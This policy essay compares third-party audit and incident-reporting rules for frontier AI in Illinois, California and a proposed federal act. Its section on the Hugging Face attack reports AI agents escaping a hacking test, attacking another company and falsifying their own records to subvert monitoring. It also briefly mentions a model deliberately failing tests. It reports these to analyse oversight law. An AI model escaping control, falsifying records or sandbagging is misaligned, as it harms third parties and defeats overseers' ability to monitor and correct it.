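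| **Publication** | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The company makes the redactions, and the Act gives the auditor no right to publish separately |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Only the state's attorney general can sue |

The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

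The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the company may still make the redactions that the Act permits. The Act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand them. This is an odd weakness, because the state could keep an unredacted report confidential.

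The Hugging Face investigators could tell readers whether OpenAI's redactions mattered. Illinois auditors finish their report before the company redacts it, and the Act gives them no right to add a note about the redactions afterwards, so they would have to negotiate for that right in their contract.

The maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, would be at least 15 times as much for the same company. However, the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and an auditor's report of a material deviation from that framework would be strong evidence. The publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, especially if its customers include banks and hospitals.

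### Passing an audit with a weak framework

The auditor mainly judges whether the company does what its framework and the Act require, not whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) accurately calls this a "compliance audit". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) uses the phrase "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could easily lead a customer to think that someone had tested the models and found them safe.

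The difference matters because the Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets each company set its own danger thresholds. Suppose that Larch 2's developer writes this rule:

> A model has dangerous hacking ability if it completes more than 150 of our 200 break-in exercises with its filters off. We will add safeguards to any such model before release.

Larch 2 completes 140. (The original Larch completed 62.) The company records the result, adds no safeguards and releases the model.

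The auditor reads the test logs, confirms the count of 140 and checks that a named executive approved the release. She finds that the company published its framework and reports on time, and correctly concludes that it has substantially complied. But Larch 2 can break into 70 per cent of the practice networks, and nobody independent has asked why the threshold was 150 or whether the exercises resemble real networks.

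Suppose a competitor sets its threshold at 40 exercises and promises that outsiders will test its safeguards before every release, but one test finishes nine days after the release. The competitor's auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The audit would make the more careful company look worse.

A company can also change its threshold. If an update to Larch 2 completed 155 exercises, the developer could raise the limit to 170, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The model might already be on sale by then. The auditor would check the publication date but would not have to find the justification convincing.

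Some parts of the Act do give the auditor reason to examine substance. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If the company announced that Larch 2 "cannot help with a major cyberattack", the auditor would have good reason to ask whether the company's tests supported this, though a cautious company could avoid the question by saying less about risk.

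Assessing internal controls may be more useful. An auditor could report, for example, that the executive responsible for safety cannot delay a launch. The framework must also explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices. As those standards become more specific, companies should find it harder to defend an unusually weak threshold.

Even a narrow compliance audit would help fill the gap that Gomez and colleagues found in checks on whether developers follow their own safety rules. Outside experts can also criticize a bad threshold in a published framework, unless the company has redacted it. But how much credit a company deserves for a clean audit depends on what it promised.

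### California's laws for auditors

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. Its successor, SB 53, originally would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

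In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that regulate auditors. SB 813 sets up a way to recognise expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register of all auditors who do certain kinds of AI audit.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California bill, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending or ending their status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have the technical skill to assess a model's risks, whether they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and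 any relevant changes in its funding.

The register opens by 1 January 2029. From that day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A private test of a model's hacking ability might therefore not count as a covered audit.

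Registered auditors must sign a statement that they followed the rules. They may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if another interest would impair their objectivity. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, which would have been a better safeguard. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

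Under the two laws, registration will be the minimum requirement for anyone who wants to do this work, and IVO status will mark auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for both bills, describes the laws as working "in tandem". It adds that Virginia has asked a commission to study whether to license auditors.

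California's "new audit requirements", as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them, apply to auditors. SB 813 states that it does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the official digest of AB 1405 mentions no such duty. A California developer could therefore ignore both laws unless another law, a customer or an insurer required it to have an audit.

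Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will not license the auditors. California will vet auditors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), without requiring anyone to hire them. A company covered by the Illinois law could choose a California-approved IVO, which would be a sensible way to show that its auditor was competent.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious. An early version would have let private bodies certify models as safe, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that certified developers would have received a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in court. Anyone injured by a certified model would have had to prove that the company had not been careful. A later version included standards that went beyond legal compliance, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls "advanced safety standards".

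Under the final law, a company's audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. That is a fair compromise, because a court can ask what the audit covered. The final law also drops the advanced standards, which is more regrettable because auditors need something to measure a weak framework against.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and any frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the danger is imminent, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Illinois will allow 72 hours to report, or 24 hours when an incident threatens death or serious injury.

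Goyal and colleagues report that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. They attribute this to a narrow definition that concerns death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Illinois's version, which follows California's closely, has four categories:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury.** The July attack is not known to have injured anyone.
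- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This would mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the attack suggests harm on that scale.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again without any known injury.
- **Deception of the developer by a model to get round its controls or monitoring.** This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

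Whether the incident fits the last category is open to dispute. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but it was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. Some of the agents falsified their own records. A state lawyer could argue that they did so to subvert monitoring, and OpenAI could answer that small falsifications did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

If the attack had counted as a reportable incident, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI had enough evidence. The company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so California's rule would have given it until about 4 August. The law as written does not always require a developer to tell the state when its AI breaks out of a test and attacks another company.

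The injury conditions are hard to justify, because a loss of control is at least as informative when it harms no one. Aviation regulators want to know about near misses because the next one may kill someone. A broader definition would produce more reports of minor faults, but few companies train models this large, so the state could probably handle the extra reports.

### The federal proposals

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

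It uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but divides developers by what they earn and spend over three years:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

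Counting spending is an improvement, because a start-up that had spent $3 billion on its models and earned $100 million would be exempt from the Illinois audit but not from this one.

The yearly audit would again compare the company's conduct with its own framework. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were specific enough, the official could stop Larch 2's developer from choosing a threshold of 150 exercises.

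The same official would license the IVOs that assess very large developers. These auditors would have to judge safety itself by deciding whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard will be very difficult to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 40, because the expected loss is $250 billion. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. The first estimate of the benefits would probably come from the developer.

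The bill does give auditors a strong reason to be careful. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Few of the other arrangements described so far would punish an auditor for being too lenient.

Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing and then in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. The IVO could not stop a release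 itself, which seems right because an elected government is more accountable for such a decision.

In return, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep general laws, such as those that protect children, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal Act. But states could not set stricter audit rules if the federal ones proved weak.

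The federal incident rule, at least, would be broader than those in Illinois and California. It would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only after persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording to make it more precise. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They have a point, particularly about speed, since the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order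 first and defend it afterwards.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could give outside testers much more time than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

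A developer can meet its duties under Illinois's SB 315 by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Overriding state laws with a federal one is politically harder. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which covers an earlier draft of the federal plan, quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling override a "non-starter".

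### Should audits be compulsory?

One objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". There is some evidence of industry influence in the states too. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

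Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and the strictest federal duties start at $5 billion over three years. Critics' usual argument that big companies will use expensive rules to crush small competitors is therefore not very persuasive here. A growing company might hesitate to cross a threshold, but an audit would be one of its smaller expenses.

It is more plausible that large developers will keep the standards weak. They write the frameworks, choose the auditors and know most about the models. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise California on standards to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge is necessary, but each company would have an interest in a standard that its own models already meet. Publishing each group's advice, and who gave it, would make self-interested advice easier to spot.

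Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, and $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered in Illinois. Staff time and delayed launches could cost more, although a yearly compliance audit does not have to delay a release.

The shortage of auditors is a better reason for caution. If ten companies each needed a team of 15, they would need 150 people, a large share of the few hundred who now assess frontier AI full-time. Accountants could do much of the compliance work, and California's register makes some allowances for licensed accountants. But an accountant could confirm that Larch 2 completed 140 exercises and may still not notice that the exercises were too hard, or that the model was deliberately failing them.

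The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without them would breed distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of her argument, saying that reliable tests remain notoriously difficult to construct and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

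That justifies phasing in the laws, as both states have done, but not waiting for the field to mature by itself, because firms have little reason to train auditors until they can expect customers. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees California's laws as groundwork for future audit requirements.

The best argument for a mandate is that OpenAI could limit what outsiders examined in both the Hugging Face investigation and the embedded pilot, where access was voluntary. A legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" would make auditors less dependent on the company's permission. The company would still pay them, so a mandate works better if someone else can license auditors and punish poor work.

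*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors, defends California's gradual approach. It says that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. The report says that California now needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One co-author has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, so there is some overlap among the people who advise on, build and regulate these models.

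California could act on the second recommendation quickly by removing the injury condition from its definition of loss of control, but the first will take longer. If California sets minimum standards for frameworks as well as for auditors, a developer could no longer pass an audit by promising very little.
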